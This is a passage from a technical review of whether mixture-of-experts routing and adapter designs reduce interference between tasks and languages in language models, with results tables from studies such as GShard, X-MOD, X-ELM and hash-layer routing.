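| With dropout | 74.7 | 75.5 |
| Without dropout | 74.0 | 73.8 |

Dropout helped in both cases, while the router helped only slightly without dropout and hurt with it.

Liu, Chang and Wu then used a single adapter and, instead of separating the tasks, added a penalty that pulls their representations closer together. This raised the eight-task average to 80.1, above every design with a router. The experiments included no single-task models, so they can't measure how much interference there was, but they are strong evidence that a routed design can score higher without routing being the cause.

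### Joint and separate training with adapters

*Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* includes the missing comparison with single-task training. It covers 15 tasks and six language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and repeats each experiment with five random seeds. It reports ROUGE scores, which measure word overlap with a reference answer. For each design, it gives the score from joint training and the difference between that score and the one from training each task separately. The averages below cover all six models, and the separate-training scores are the joint scores minus that difference.

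| Design | Trained separately | Trained jointly | Effect of joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary adapter | 54.0 | 52.8 | −1.1 |
| LoRAMoE, adapters with a router | 53.8 | 52.8 | −1.0 |
| BADIT, regrouped adapters | 54.0 | 54.7 | +0.7 |

Ordinary joint training lowers performance by about 1 point, and LoRAMoE recovers less than 0.2 points of that. LoRAMoE reduces the drop in four of the six language models and increases it in the other two, including Llama3-8B, where it grows from 1.0 to 2.0 points.

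BADIT, the paper's own method, does much better. It has no advantage over an ordinary adapter when trained on each task separately, so its whole lead appears in joint training. Reduced interference would produce this pattern, but so would more transfer between tasks.

BADIT divides the most important parts of each original weight matrix among several adapters. During training, it keeps regrouping these parts so that those with similar gradients share an adapter and different adapters have nearly perpendicular gradients. It doesn't assign experts to tasks, and tasks can still use the same adapters.

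Regrouping and the special starting weights both improve BADIT's results. In the three largest models, the average joint score was 56.0 for full BADIT, 54.9 without regrouping and 55.3 without the special starting weights. LoRAMoE scored 54.1 with the same number and rank of adapters as BADIT, so extra capacity probably doesn't explain the difference. How a model organizes its experts seems to matter more here than whether it has a router.

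Another approach is to separate the training itself. *Tensorized Clustered LoRA Merging for Multi-Task Interference* (2025) groups similar training examples and trains an adapter on each group. With Phi-3, ten such adapters averaged 68.9%, compared with 65.4% for one jointly trained adapter and 66.6% for the original model without fine-tuning. The gains were mostly in question answering and minimal in common-sense reasoning. Ten adapters hold ten times as many weights as one of the same rank, so some of the improvement could come from the added capacity.

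*TT-LoRA MoE* (2025) trains a separate adapter for each of 17 tasks, freezes them all, and only then trains a router to choose among them. The combined model scored about as well as the separate adapters, because learning one task never changes another task's adapter and only a wrong choice by the router can lower performance. However, tasks can't help each other during training, so a small task like RTE would lose the large benefit it gets from MNLI.

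## Does expert routing reduce interference between languages?

Sparse models lose much less performance than dense models of equal computation when they take on more languages. However, they also store far more weights, and in an older translation experiment a larger dense model removed about as much of the loss as experts did. These results show that sparse capacity reduces the loss from adding languages at a given amount of computation, but they don't show that routers separate languages. Designs that reserve weights for each language do separate them, at least partly, and can add a new language without changing how the model handles the old ones.

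### From 12 languages to 200

In the added-task test described earlier, Dag and colleagues found that increasing the number of languages from 12 to 200 hurt performance on the original 12 by 83% less with 32 experts than in a dense model. The result comes from 64 models, one for each combination of 1, 4, 16 or 32 experts, 1, 12, 50 or 200 languages, and 93, 190, 349 or 590 million active parameters. The models with one expert are dense, and the others send each token to one expert per layer.

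Each language set contains the smaller ones. English makes up 19.4% of the text with 12 languages and 5.7% with 200, so keeping the same amount of English requires about 3.4 times as much text in total. These are the average changes in loss on the languages common to both mixtures, with equal text for each language:

| Expansion | Dense | 4 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
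| 1 to 12 languages | +0.108 | +0.049 | +0.050 | +0.042 |
| 12 to 50 languages | +0.023 | +0.021 | +0.007 | −0.003 |
| 50 to 200 languages | +0.036 | +0.019 | −0.002 | −0.005 |
| 12 to 200 languages | +0.080 | +0.065 | +0.032 | +0.014 |

An increase of 0.080 means the model typically gives the correct token about 8% less probability, and an increase of 0.014 means about 1% less. The rows don't sum because they cover different languages and lengths of training. Using four experts removes only 20% of the penalty for going from 12 languages to 200, and using 16 removes 60%.

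The result held in repeat runs. With 190 million active parameters, 32 experts reduced the penalty by 83.6%, 82.6% and 66.4% across three random seeds. With some of the 12 languages replaced, the reductions ranged from 77% to 93%. In a second grid of 64 models, all trained with the same learning rate, 32 experts eliminated the average penalty.

When the mixture grew from 50 languages to 200, using 32 experts instead of a dense model lowered the change in loss by about 0.04 each for high-, medium- and low-resource languages. The dense model's loss rose less for medium- and low-resource languages, so with 32 experts their loss fell, while loss for high-resource languages still rose slightly.

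The advantage is less consistent when the total amount of training is fixed instead of the amount of text per language. After 4 billion tokens, 32 experts lowered the largest models' loss on the original 12 languages by about as much in the 12-language mixture (0.168) as in the 200-language mixture (0.162). After 32 billion tokens, the reduction was larger in the 200-language mixture (0.196, compared with 0.110).

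### What the scaling law adds

Dag and colleagues also fitted a formula to 26,300 measurements of loss. It extends the ATLAS scaling law to models with experts:

L = L∞ + A × E^δ × K^φ ÷ N^α + B × E^ω × K^ψ × N^ζ ÷ D^β

As in ATLAS, K is the number of languages, the term with A is the loss due to limited capacity, and the term with B is the loss due to limited text. E is the number of experts, and N is now the number of active parameters only. L∞, A and B differ by language.

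In the capacity term, α varies with the number of experts and the number of languages, so the benefit of extra active parameters can depend on both. In the text term, N^ζ allows the benefit of the same text to increase or decrease with model size, and β varies with the number of experts.

Many of the 200 languages have so little text that the model must reread it, so D counts repeated text at a discount:

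D = U + (U ÷ r) × (1 − e^(−r × R))

Here U is the amount of distinct text, R is the number of passes after the first, and r sets how quickly repetition loses its value. Suppose a language has 1 billion distinct tokens and the model reads them five times. With an r of 0.5, the 5 billion tokens count as about 2.7 billion distinct ones.

The formula suggests that experts can lower the penalty just by shrinking the capacity term, as a larger dense model would. In the version that Dag and colleagues chose, φ and ψ don't depend on the number of experts, so adding languages multiplies the capacity term by the same factor in dense and sparse models. If that factor is 1.1, the penalty is 0.10 when the capacity term is 1 and 0.05 when it is 0.5. Letting φ and ψ vary with the number of experts did not improve this version's predictions, though it slightly improved those of a simpler version.

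Dag and colleagues withheld part of the grid and predicted it from the rest with a typical error of 0.033, compared with 0.046 for the best earlier formula they adapted. For a larger model with 1.15 billion active parameters, the error was 0.173. This is more than twice the dense penalty for going from 12 languages to 200, so the formula does not yet reliably predict interference in larger models.

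### More experts or more weights?

The 32-expert models store 7 to 17 times as many weights as the dense models with the same number of active parameters, and these extra weights may explain much of the 83% reduction. The routing patterns don't establish whether they do, since the routing of different languages did not consistently differ more where experts helped more.

One comparison in the study holds storage nearly constant. A model with 93 million active parameters and 16 experts stores 376 million weights, and one with 190 million active parameters and 4 experts stores 381 million. Given equal computation, the 4-expert model had a loss 0.011 lower on the original 12 languages when both models trained only on those languages. When both trained on 200 languages, the 16-expert model's loss on the original 12 was lower by 0.018.

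Adding experts therefore helped more as the number of languages grew, even without more storage. But the 16-expert model has half as many active parameters, so it can process about twice as much text with the same computation. The extra text matters more with 200 languages, because each gets a smaller share. The result may therefore come from more training rather than better separation between languages.

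Adding experts also increases GPU time, even when the number of active parameters stays the same. In this implementation, 32-expert models took 1.69 times as many GPU-hours as dense models of the same active size trained on the same number of tokens. Dag and colleagues did not tune the software for speed, so the gap could probably be smaller.

### Individual languages and benchmarks

Experts don't protect every language. The expansion from 50 languages to 200 used a model with 32 experts, and restoring the average loss on the original 50 still left 32 of those languages worse off, including both high- and low-resource ones. Giving the original languages the same amount of text as before took 1.75 times the original computation, and restoring their average loss took 1.92 times. A model trained with 2.32 times the original computation matched or improved on the earlier loss for all 50.

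Results on the 14 benchmarks are less uniform than the loss results. On FLORES and NTREX, two collections of text from outside the training data, the penalty for going from 12 languages to 200 was 20% to 62% smaller with 32 experts. These comparisons hold total training constant, so part of the penalty comes from having less text per language.

On MultiBLiMP, which tests grammar, experts also helped more with 200 languages than with 12. On HellaSwag and XStoryCloze, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, experts raised accuracy in both mixtures but helped less with 200 languages. Other benchmarks showed no clear pattern. Some were too hard for models of this size. For example, most multilingual models scored about 26% on Global MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test, which is barely better than guessing.

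### GShard and translation into English

Researchers used expert routing for multilingual translation well before anyone ran such a controlled test. In *GShard*, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained models on about 13 billion examples to translate 100 languages into English. They replaced every other feed-forward layer with up to 2,048 experts, and the router sent each token to at most two of them.

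| Model | Stored parameters | Average BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 100 separate models | 0.4 billion each | 30.8 |
| Dense, 96 layers | 2.3 billion | 36.9 |
| 128 experts, 12 layers | 12.5 billion | 36.7 |
| 512 experts, 12 layers | 50 billion | 40.0 |
| 2,048 experts, 12 layers | 200 billion | 41.3 |
| 128 experts, 36 layers | 37 billion | 39.0 |
| 2,048 experts, 36 layers | 600 billion | 44.3 |

The largest model took four days to train on 2,048 chip cores. That was about a tenth of the computing time of the dense model, and less than that of the 100 separate models combined.

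In Lepikhin and colleagues' experiments, adding experts helped high-resource languages most. They argue that these languages need more capacity, while low-resource languages depend on what the model learns from others. The dense model and the 12-layer model with 128 experts had almost the same average score, but the dense model did better on the languages with the least data. Lepikhin and colleagues attribute this to the dense model's weights being fully shared. But the dense model also had eight times as many layers, and depth helped all languages in their other experiments.

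These scores don't measure how much interference the experts removed, because every joint model learned all 100 languages. They are also for translation into English, where Shaham and colleagues later found little interference. The gains over separate models therefore probably come in large part from transfer between languages and the size of the models.

### Routing by token or by language

In *Beyond Distillation*, Kudugunta, Huang and colleagues (2021) compared ways of routing between the same number of experts. They trained translation models on 15 languages to and from English, with 32 experts in every other layer and two active at a time. Task-level routing chose experts by either target language or language pair. A model can also use different routing methods in its encoder, which reads the source sentence, and its decoder, which writes the translation.

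The averages below are calculated from the scores for individual language pairs, except those for the separate models, which are the published averages. They exclude French–German translation, for which the joint models had no training data. High-resource pairs have more than a million examples.

| Model | Stored parameters | High-resource pairs | Low-resource pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | One model per pair | 28.2 | 11.8 |
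| Dense, joint | 142 million | 24.7 | 15.9 |
| Larger dense, joint | 473 million | 28.6 | About 18 |
| Experts by token | 533 million | 28.2 | 16.3 |
| Experts by target language | 533 million | 27.8 | 17.3 |
| By token in the encoder, by target language in the decoder | 533 million | 28.9 | 17.4 |

In the small dense model, joint training lowers scores on high-resource pairs by 3.5 points. All three expert models recover most or all of that loss and keep the gains on low-resource pairs. The larger dense model, which appears only in the paper's appendix, makes this weaker evidence for separating languages than it would otherwise seem.

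But the larger dense model recovers the loss too, with slightly fewer stored parameters than the expert models. (Its published low-resource average is 18.9, but that includes an English-to-Lithuanian score of 26.1, which is identical to its score in the opposite direction and about twice the other models' scores. A score of 14 would make the average 18.0.) Extra capacity can therefore explain most of the experts' advantage over the small dense model. The expert models use much less compute than the larger dense model, which uses roughly five times as many encoder and decoder weights per token.

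The dense baseline was also poorly suited to joint training, because its size and sampling temperature of 5 are similar to those at which Shaham and colleagues found strong interference.

Expert models that store the same number of weights performed differently depending on how they chose experts. Choosing by target language in the decoder, which produces the output, gave the best results. Choosing by the average representation of a sentence did no better than the small dense model. A fixed assignment of experts to tasks did worse, scoring 10.2 points for translation out of English, compared with 17.5 for the dense model. Giving each task its own experts may therefore not help if the assignment is poor.

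The main practical advantage of task-level routing is speed. Because it loads only one language's decoder experts, its peak translation speed was 1.9 times that of token-level routing. The usual alternative is to distill the token-level model into a small dense one, but on eight language pairs the distilled model kept less than half of the token-level model's gain over ordinary joint training.

Kudugunta and colleagues then trained models with 128 experts and 13 billion parameters on 204 language pairs. Task-level routing in the decoder was now 2.6 times as fast as token-level routing, but its effect on quality depended on the direction:

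| Decoder routing | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model, no routing | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| By token | 36.3 | 20.5 |
| By language pair | 35.5 | 20.7 |
| By target language | 34.9 | 20.8 |

They suggest that token-level routing does better into English because it doesn't divide the decoder's experts between tasks, which allows more transfer. This fits the result for routing by language pair, but not the result for routing by target language, which scores lowest even though it sends all translation into English through the same decoder experts. Those pairs more likely have too little capacity in the decoder.

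### A module for each language

Developers can also build the separation into the model. *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers* (Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) introduced X-MOD, an encoder that has a small added network, or module, for each language in every layer. The model uses the language label to select the module. All languages still share the attention and feed-forward layers, so X-MOD separates languages in only part of the network.

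Pfeiffer and colleagues compared X-MOD with a control model of the same design in which all languages share one set of modules. Both models therefore do the same computation per token and train the same number of weights for any one language, but X-MOD stores more parameters. The shared part has 270 million parameters and each language's modules have 7 million, so with 60 languages X-MOD stores about 690 million and the control 277 million. Pfeiffer and colleagues did not enlarge the control to match because that would have increased its computation.

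"Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers" compares X-MOD with a control model, training both on 13, 30, 60 and 75 languages. One set of runs used longer training as languages were added, so that each original language kept the same number of examples. The control still got worse, while X-MOD held steady or improved slightly.

With 13 languages and the shorter training time, the control had a small lead, so X-MOD was not simply a better model from the start. Its advantage appeared as the number of languages grew, as one would expect if modules reduced interference. These are the average results with 60 languages, after fine-tuning on English and testing on English and other languages:

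| Test | One module for all | One module per language |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI) | 72.5 | 73.5 |
| Finding names in text | 58.8 | 62.8 |
| Answering questions (XQuAD) | 70.4 | 72.8 |
| Answering questions (MLQA) | 64.2 | 66.7 |

Swahili, which has little text, gained more than most languages, rising from 62.1 to 66.9 on XNLI and from 57.2 to 73.4 on named-entity recognition. But the 75-language version was less stable, probably because the last 15 languages had very little text, so their modules received too few updates.

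To add a language later, developers freeze the existing model and train only a new module and new token embeddings. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, this adds about 30 million weights. The old languages can't get worse, because none of the weights they use change. On XNLI, languages added this way did as well as languages included from the start.

The modules had to be present from the start of training, though. When Pfeiffer and colleagues added language-specific adapters to a finished dense model, performance stayed close to the dense model's and did not recover what that model had lost. They tested only one split of training time between the model and the adapters, so training the adapters for longer might have helped more.

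### A separate model for each group

X-ELM separates languages completely. In *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models*, Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2024) copied a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters and trained each copy on a different part of a 16-language collection. Each copy, or expert, is an entire language model that shares no weights with the others after the split. At inference, a user can run only the expert for the relevant language, which takes no more compute than running the original model.

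The dense baseline continued training on all the languages, using as many tokens as all the experts together. The table gives average perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better:

| Model | 10.5 billion tokens | 21 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 12.97 | 12.68 |
| 8 experts, grouped by similar documents | 12.70 | 12.33 |
| 8 experts, pairs of similar languages | 12.19 | 11.77 |
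| 16 experts, one language each | 12.94 | Not reported |

With equal training, the experts for language pairs beat the dense model on all 16 languages, by 0.91 on average after 21 billion tokens. (The paper's text gives an average gain of 1.20, but this compares experts trained on 21 billion tokens with a dense model trained on half as many.)

Part of the gain may come from a different balance of training data. Hindi makes up 2.1% of the text collection, but each expert received an eighth of the training tokens, and Hindi shared its expert with only one other language. If the dense model sampled languages in proportion to their text, it trained on far less Hindi than that expert did. Hindi also gained the most from the experts, with perplexity falling from 13.68 to 10.52.

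Grouping documents by similarity offers a rough check on the effect of rebalancing, because the groups have about equal amounts of text and so keep each language closer to its natural share. Experts trained on these groups beat the dense model by only 0.35, and results for Hindi and Swahili got worse. This suggests that rebalancing accounts for much of the larger gain, though the two groupings also differ in which languages they put together.

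Experts trained on pairs of languages did better than single-language experts on every language except Swahili, which was paired with Vietnamese, a distant language. Training with a related language can therefore help more than the interference hurts. However, each single-language expert trained on half as many tokens in total, which may have contributed to the difference.

The improvements in perplexity barely carried over to other tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the experts for language pairs scored 44.2% on XNLI and the dense model 44.3%. On XStoryCloze, the experts scored 57.8% and the dense model 56.1%, but the original model had already scored 57.8% before any further training.

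X-ELM's clearest advantage is in adding new languages. Blevins and colleagues added Azerbaijani, Hebrew, Polish and Swedish by copying the expert for a related language and training the copy on both languages. The Hebrew expert, copied from the Arabic one, reached a perplexity of 26.2, compared with 53.1 when they continued training the dense model on all four new languages and their relatives. The dense model's perplexity on languages left out of this training rose by 1.91 on average. The existing experts did not change, but each new language required storing another 1.7 billion parameters.

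### Learned and assigned separation

Assigning separate weights to each language guarantees that developers can train a new language without changing any weight that an old language uses. To get the same guarantee with a learned router, they would have to freeze the weights that all languages share, and the new language would then have to rely on shared weights trained only on the old languages.

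The drawback is that someone must decide in advance which languages belong together and how much capacity each one gets. *Group then Scale* (2025) tries to derive the groups from the model itself and reports that specialized experts make it easier to learn new languages while retaining old ones. It decides the grouping by fine-tuning the model on each language, so the amount of fine-tuning grows with the number of languages.

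Learned routing needs no language labels and can share weights between languages wherever that lowers the loss, but it may not separate languages at all. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) found that training on balanced Hebrew and English text moved tokens toward experts that both languages used. By contrast, *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) found that some experts in late layers were important for keeping the output in the right language.

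Kudugunta and colleagues directly compared routing by token with routing by language and found that neither was better in every case. The differences were usually about one point, much less than the 3.5 points that high-resource language pairs regained with either more experts or a larger dense model.

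## Do trained routers send different tasks to different experts?

Trained routers only partly separate tasks. Different languages use different experts in early and late layers, but many of the same ones in middle layers. Different subjects, such as law and mathematics, share most of their heavily used experts, though some less-used experts are used more for one subject. More separation isn't always better, since pushing languages toward the same middle-layer experts slightly improved accuracy. A 2021 study also found that sending each word to a fixed expert worked about as well as learned routing.

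### Measuring specialization

Researchers usually run a trained model on text from several domains, such as school subjects or languages, and record which experts it uses. An invented layer with four experts shows how the main measures work. Each token goes to one expert, and the table gives each expert's share of each domain's tokens.

| Expert | Law | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
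| 2 | 30% | 40% |
| 3 | 25% | 5% |
| 4 | 5% | 25% |

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two domains' most-used experts. It is the number of experts on both domains' lists divided by the number on at least one. The result depends on how many experts the researcher lists for each domain. Suppose experts 1 and 2 are the two most used in both domains, but the third most used differs. With two experts per list, the index is 2 ÷ 2 = 1. With three, the domains share two of four experts, and the index is 0.5.

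The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly a layer uses its experts. It is 0 when all experts receive equal numbers of tokens and close to 1 when one of many experts receives them all. Averaged over the two domains, the four experts receive 35%, 35%, 15% and 15% of the tokens, which gives a coefficient of 0.2. As with load balancing, even use would not show whether the domains used different experts.

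Another approach is to calculate what share of an expert's tokens comes from each domain. If the two domains have equally many tokens, law supplies 25 ÷ 30, or 83%, of the tokens that reach expert 3. Expert 3 is therefore mostly a law expert, even though law tokens go to experts 1 and 2 more often. Such experts may do little to reduce interference. By the earlier calculation for overlapping experts, this routing would lower the cosine between the two domains' gradients by only 16%.

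These measures describe how a model uses its experts, but not whether its performance depends on that use. To test this, researchers switch experts off (masking) or raise their router scores (steering) and see how performance changes.

### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that the same few experts dominate whatever the subject. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into nine domains and averaged the router's weights over the questions in each. In every layer, they then compared the domains' *k* most-used experts, where *k* is the number of experts the model uses per token.

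| Model | Experts used per token | Mean Jaccard index | Lowest Jaccard index | Mean Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

An index of 0.87 for lists of eight experts means that two domains typically share seven or all eight. Two random lists of eight from 64 would share one on average. The comparison leaves out the two experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite that process every token, so the overlap is among experts that could have specialized.

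The Gini coefficients add little to the finding that the domains share experts. If every domain used the same k of N experts equally, the coefficient would be 1 − k/N, which is 0.88 for OLMoE, 0.91 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.94 for Qwen3. The measured values are only slightly higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger pools of experts amplify the dominance of a few, but Qwen3 would have the highest coefficient anyway because it uses the smallest fraction of its experts.

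They call the core of this shared group the standing committee. To qualify, an expert must be among the most used in more than 80% of the domains, and its rank must be both high on average and steady. Each committee has one to five members. According to the paper's abstract, the committees consistently receive most of the routing weight, but its tables show this in only 10 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's 26 expert layers, 5 of Qwen3's 48 and none of OLMoE's 16.

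Masking the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which removes one to three experts, lowered accuracy on MMLU from 39% to between 3% and 12%. The share of questions left unanswered rose from 3% to more than a third. The model did worse than chance even on the questions it answered, so masking seems to have disrupted answering in general. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not mask random experts, or equally busy experts outside the committee, for comparison. The result therefore shows that these experts matter, but not that they matter because they belong to the committee.

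The high overlap may also depend on where they measured it. They recorded routing at the last token of each question. A multiple-choice prompt probably ends the same way whatever the subject, and the model always has to choose an answer next.

They repeated the analysis on web text in ten languages, divided into four groups, to check that the exam format was not responsible for the result. DeepSeek-V2-Lite again had small committees, but mostly with different members. In the 14 layers listed for both kinds of text, the web-text committees have 28 members in total, and only 8 of them also belong to the exam committee for the same layer. About one would be expected by chance, so some experts do seem to be important for both kinds of text. The strict definition of membership may exaggerate the difference between the committees, since a heavily used expert can narrowly miss qualifying.

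Committee membership also depends on how many experts the router selects for each token. When Wang and colleagues reduced this number from eight to six in OLMoE, only 39% of the original members remained.

### Where languages separate

Routing differs more clearly between languages than between subjects. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave four models the same passages in English and 12 other languages. For each passage, they averaged the weights the router assigned to experts over all the tokens, then measured how far each language's average diverged from the English average.

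Routing for other languages diverged from routing for English strongly in the first and last layers, but only weakly in the middle. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In OLMoE, which was trained mainly on English, it appeared only for languages the model could partly handle, such as French and Chinese. For Bambara, which none of the models handled well, routing stayed different from English routing in the middle layers too.

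In the middle layers, languages with routing closer to English scored higher on a reading test about the same passages. The correlation between divergence from English routing and accuracy ranged from −0.80 to −0.95 in OLMoE and from −0.40 to −0.60 in GPT-OSS-20B. This doesn't show that similar routing causes better performance, because a language with more training text might have both.

*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* found the same pattern across layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B and tested it by masking. It counts a frequently used expert as exclusive to a language if that language accounts for more than a set share of the expert's use. The table shows average accuracy on MGSM, a set of mathematics word problems, in eight languages:

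| Layers with masked experts | Masking the tested language's own experts | Masking another language's experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| Early | 73.1 | 83.3 |
| Middle | 83.6 | 84.2 |
| Late | 78.4 | 84.2 |

The last column is a control, which the committee experiment lacked. Masking experts exclusive to other languages did little harm, so the damage in the early and late layers was specific to the language. The small effect in the middle layers is harder to interpret because these layers have fewer exclusive experts, so masking removed less.

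Masking early experts hurt two low-resource languages most. Accuracy fell from 54.8 to 6.8 in Swahili and from 84.8 to 53.6 in Bengali, while the other six languages lost 2 points on average.

Late experts mattered more for writing in the correct language than for solving the problem. When the researchers masked the late German experts, accuracy on German problems rose slightly, from 88.8 to 90.4, but the score for answering in German fell from 86.0 to 12.4.

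### Steering languages toward the same experts

Bandarkar and colleagues tested whether pushing languages together in the middle layers hurts performance, as it should if separating them were always useful. They first looked for experts that a model used much more often for English mathematics or medicine than for general English text. Few met this standard. For mathematics, they selected 22 of the 3,584 experts in Qwen3's middle layers.

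They then raised these experts' router scores when the model answered questions in other languages. Across three models, average accuracy outside English rose by 1.4 to 2.6 points on MGSM and by 0.7 to 1.0 points on medical questions. The researchers chose the steering settings separately for each model and test, which may have inflated the gains. Accuracy in English stayed the same or fell in five of the six comparisons.

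Using layers slightly outside the middle ones made results worse. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* reports the same contrast with a different steering method. Steering middle layers toward experts associated with English raised average accuracy on a mathematics test in six other languages from 80.8 to 82.7, while steering early or late layers lowered it.

These results suggest that languages benefit from having separate experts for reading and writing but sharing experts for the reasoning in between. They don't directly measure interference, because the researchers changed the routing only after training.

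### Do the findings disagree?

OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B appear in both the committee study and the first multilingual study, so the choice of models can't explain the different conclusions. The main difference is that Wang and colleagues mostly compared subjects within English, whereas the multilingual studies compared languages. Bandarkar and colleagues also compared mathematics and medicine with general text, and found differences that were weaker than those between languages and largest in the middle layers. Both studies therefore find that subjects share many experts.

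The studies also measured routing at different points. Bandarkar and colleagues considered using only the last token but rejected this because routing varies strongly from token to token. They instead averaged over the whole passage, which includes the specialist words that distinguish one subject from another. Wang and colleagues report that words such as "the" and "which" repeatedly go to committee experts, while chemical symbols and financial terms go to many different experts depending on the context.

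Finally, an expert can be specialized without being among the most used. In the invented layer above, the tasks share the same two most-used experts, but counting where each expert's tokens come from also identifies a law expert and a mathematics expert.

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) takes the second approach with individual neurons, the small units inside each expert. It finds neurons associated with only one domain, then divides each domain's share of these neurons within an expert by its share overall. A ratio above 1 means that the domain is overrepresented in that expert. No expert can have a ratio above 1 for every domain, so heavy use alone can't explain a high ratio. For each domain, the study found experts with high ratios in every layer it examined. But the ratios average 1 across experts, so random variation alone would push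 some above 1, and how high they are is more informative than the fact that some exceed 1.

Whether an expert counts as specialized also depends on the threshold. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* counts an expert as specific to Hebrew or English if its average router weights for the two languages have a relative difference above 0.1. By this lenient standard, 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen base model were language-specific, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model. Bandarkar and colleagues required a difference of at least 30 percentage points in how often the model used an expert. At that threshold, none of the experts that specialized in a language also specialized in mathematics or medicine.

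Subjects may be the wrong categories for measuring how experts specialize. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that experts perform narrow operations, often within one domain, such as processing legal citations. Two subjects could then share many experts, even highly specialized ones, because both need the same grammar and formatting.

### One expert per task is possible

*A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* proves that a one-layer model can give every task its own expert. Each task in the proof consists of facts, such as which country a city is in, and sentence templates, such as "X is located in Y".

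The construction works as follows:

1. One attention head represents the template without the subject, and another represents the subject.
2. The router reads only the template and chooses the expert for that task.
3. One part of the expert predicts the next word of the template, and another part looks up the fact.

An expert needs at most L × T + N hidden units, where L is the length of the longest template, T is the number of templates for the task and N is the maximum number of facts for the task. With five templates of up to ten words and at most 200 facts, that is 250 units. This limit doesn't depend on how many other tasks the model has learned.

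The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. It also seems to require that the preceding words identify the task. In one of the paper's examples, two different tasks use the templates "X is in Y" and "X is spoken widely in Y", so a router that ignores the subject can't distinguish them after "X is".

In the paper's experiments, tasks lined up with experts only with the added loss mentioned earlier. The researchers trained small one-layer models on 10 to 40 tasks with up to nine experts. The added loss penalizes the router for each token it doesn't send to the expert assigned to the token's task:

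task-routing loss = −average of log(probability of the assigned expert)

Several tasks had to share an expert when there were more tasks than experts. These are the average accuracies, calculated from the published results for each number of tasks and experts:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One expert | 87.9% |
| Several experts, ordinary loss | 89.1% |
| Several experts, with load balancing | 88.9% |
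| Several experts, with task-routing loss | 90.1% |

The paper describes accuracy as comparable, but the task-routing loss gave the best result in 14 of the 16 settings with several experts. Clear separation therefore seems to have improved accuracy, but only by about 1 point.

There may have been little interference to remove. With one expert, accuracy was 88.8% on 10 tasks and on 40, though it was lower for intermediate numbers of tasks. The experiments also include no single-task models for comparison.

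### Learned routing and perfect routing

Separation matters more when many tasks require different answers to the same input. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) created artificial tasks of this kind. Each example contains numbers and a label for the rule to apply to them. One rule might require 2x + y and another x − 3y.

They trained about 20,000 small models on 2 to 32 rules and compared four designs:

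- **Single network.** One network receives the numbers and the label.
- **Learned routing.** The model has one module, or expert, per rule and learns to weight the modules from the numbers and the label.
- **Learned routing from the label alone.** The numbers can't influence the choice of module.
- **Perfect routing.** The label directly selects the module for that rule.

Perfect routing performed best in most comparisons, and its advantage was greatest with many rules. With few rules, a single network often did as well or better. Learned routing usually beat the single network, but only by a small margin. It left some modules almost unused while others handled several rules, and this imbalance got worse as the number of rules grew. Routing by the label alone helped, but the modules still didn't divide the rules cleanly.

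Giving a router the task label is therefore not enough to make it separate tasks. However, these models weighted all the modules instead of choosing a few, and they did not use load balancing, which Mittal and colleagues suggest as a possible remedy. A modern expert model might use its modules more evenly.

An assignment of tasks to experts that looks sensible to people may not be the best one. The survey *Modular Deep Learning* (2023) describes a 2022 result in which learned routing could outperform modules chosen by human experts, even on simulated tasks designed to require particular skills.

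### Fixed routing

Expert models can also work well without learning how to route at all. Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, used a fixed table that assigns each token in the vocabulary to one expert. The word "bank" always goes to the same expert, whether the text is about rivers or money. They compared this with the learned router of Switch Transformer, an earlier expert model. These are the perplexities on Reddit discussions (lower is better):

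| Model | Stored parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 222 million | 24.90 |
| 64 experts in one layer, learned routing | 751 million | 23.65 |
| 64 experts in one layer, fixed routing | 751 million | 23.16 |
| 16 experts in each of five layers, learned routing | 852 million | 23.00 |
| 16 experts in each of five layers, fixed routing | 852 million | 23.21 |
| Deeper dense model, with more computation | 755 million | 22.72 |

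Fixed routing did better with many experts in one layer, and learned routing did better with fewer experts in several layers. In both cases, fixed routing provided most of the improvement over the small dense model.

Perplexity depended on how the table divided the vocabulary among experts. Sending similar tokens to the same expert gave a perplexity of 23.90, worse than the 23.22 from a random assignment. Spreading similar tokens over different experts gave 23.17. Roller and colleagues suggest that similar tokens need separate weights because telling them apart requires fine distinctions. Routing by a token's position in the text was no better than the dense model.

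A fixed table that assigns words to experts can't separate tasks that use the same words, so better perplexity in an expert model is not evidence that its router separates tasks. The study didn't measure interference, and its largest models had 4.5 billion parameters. The newer models in this section all use learned routers.

### Poor choices on uncertain tokens

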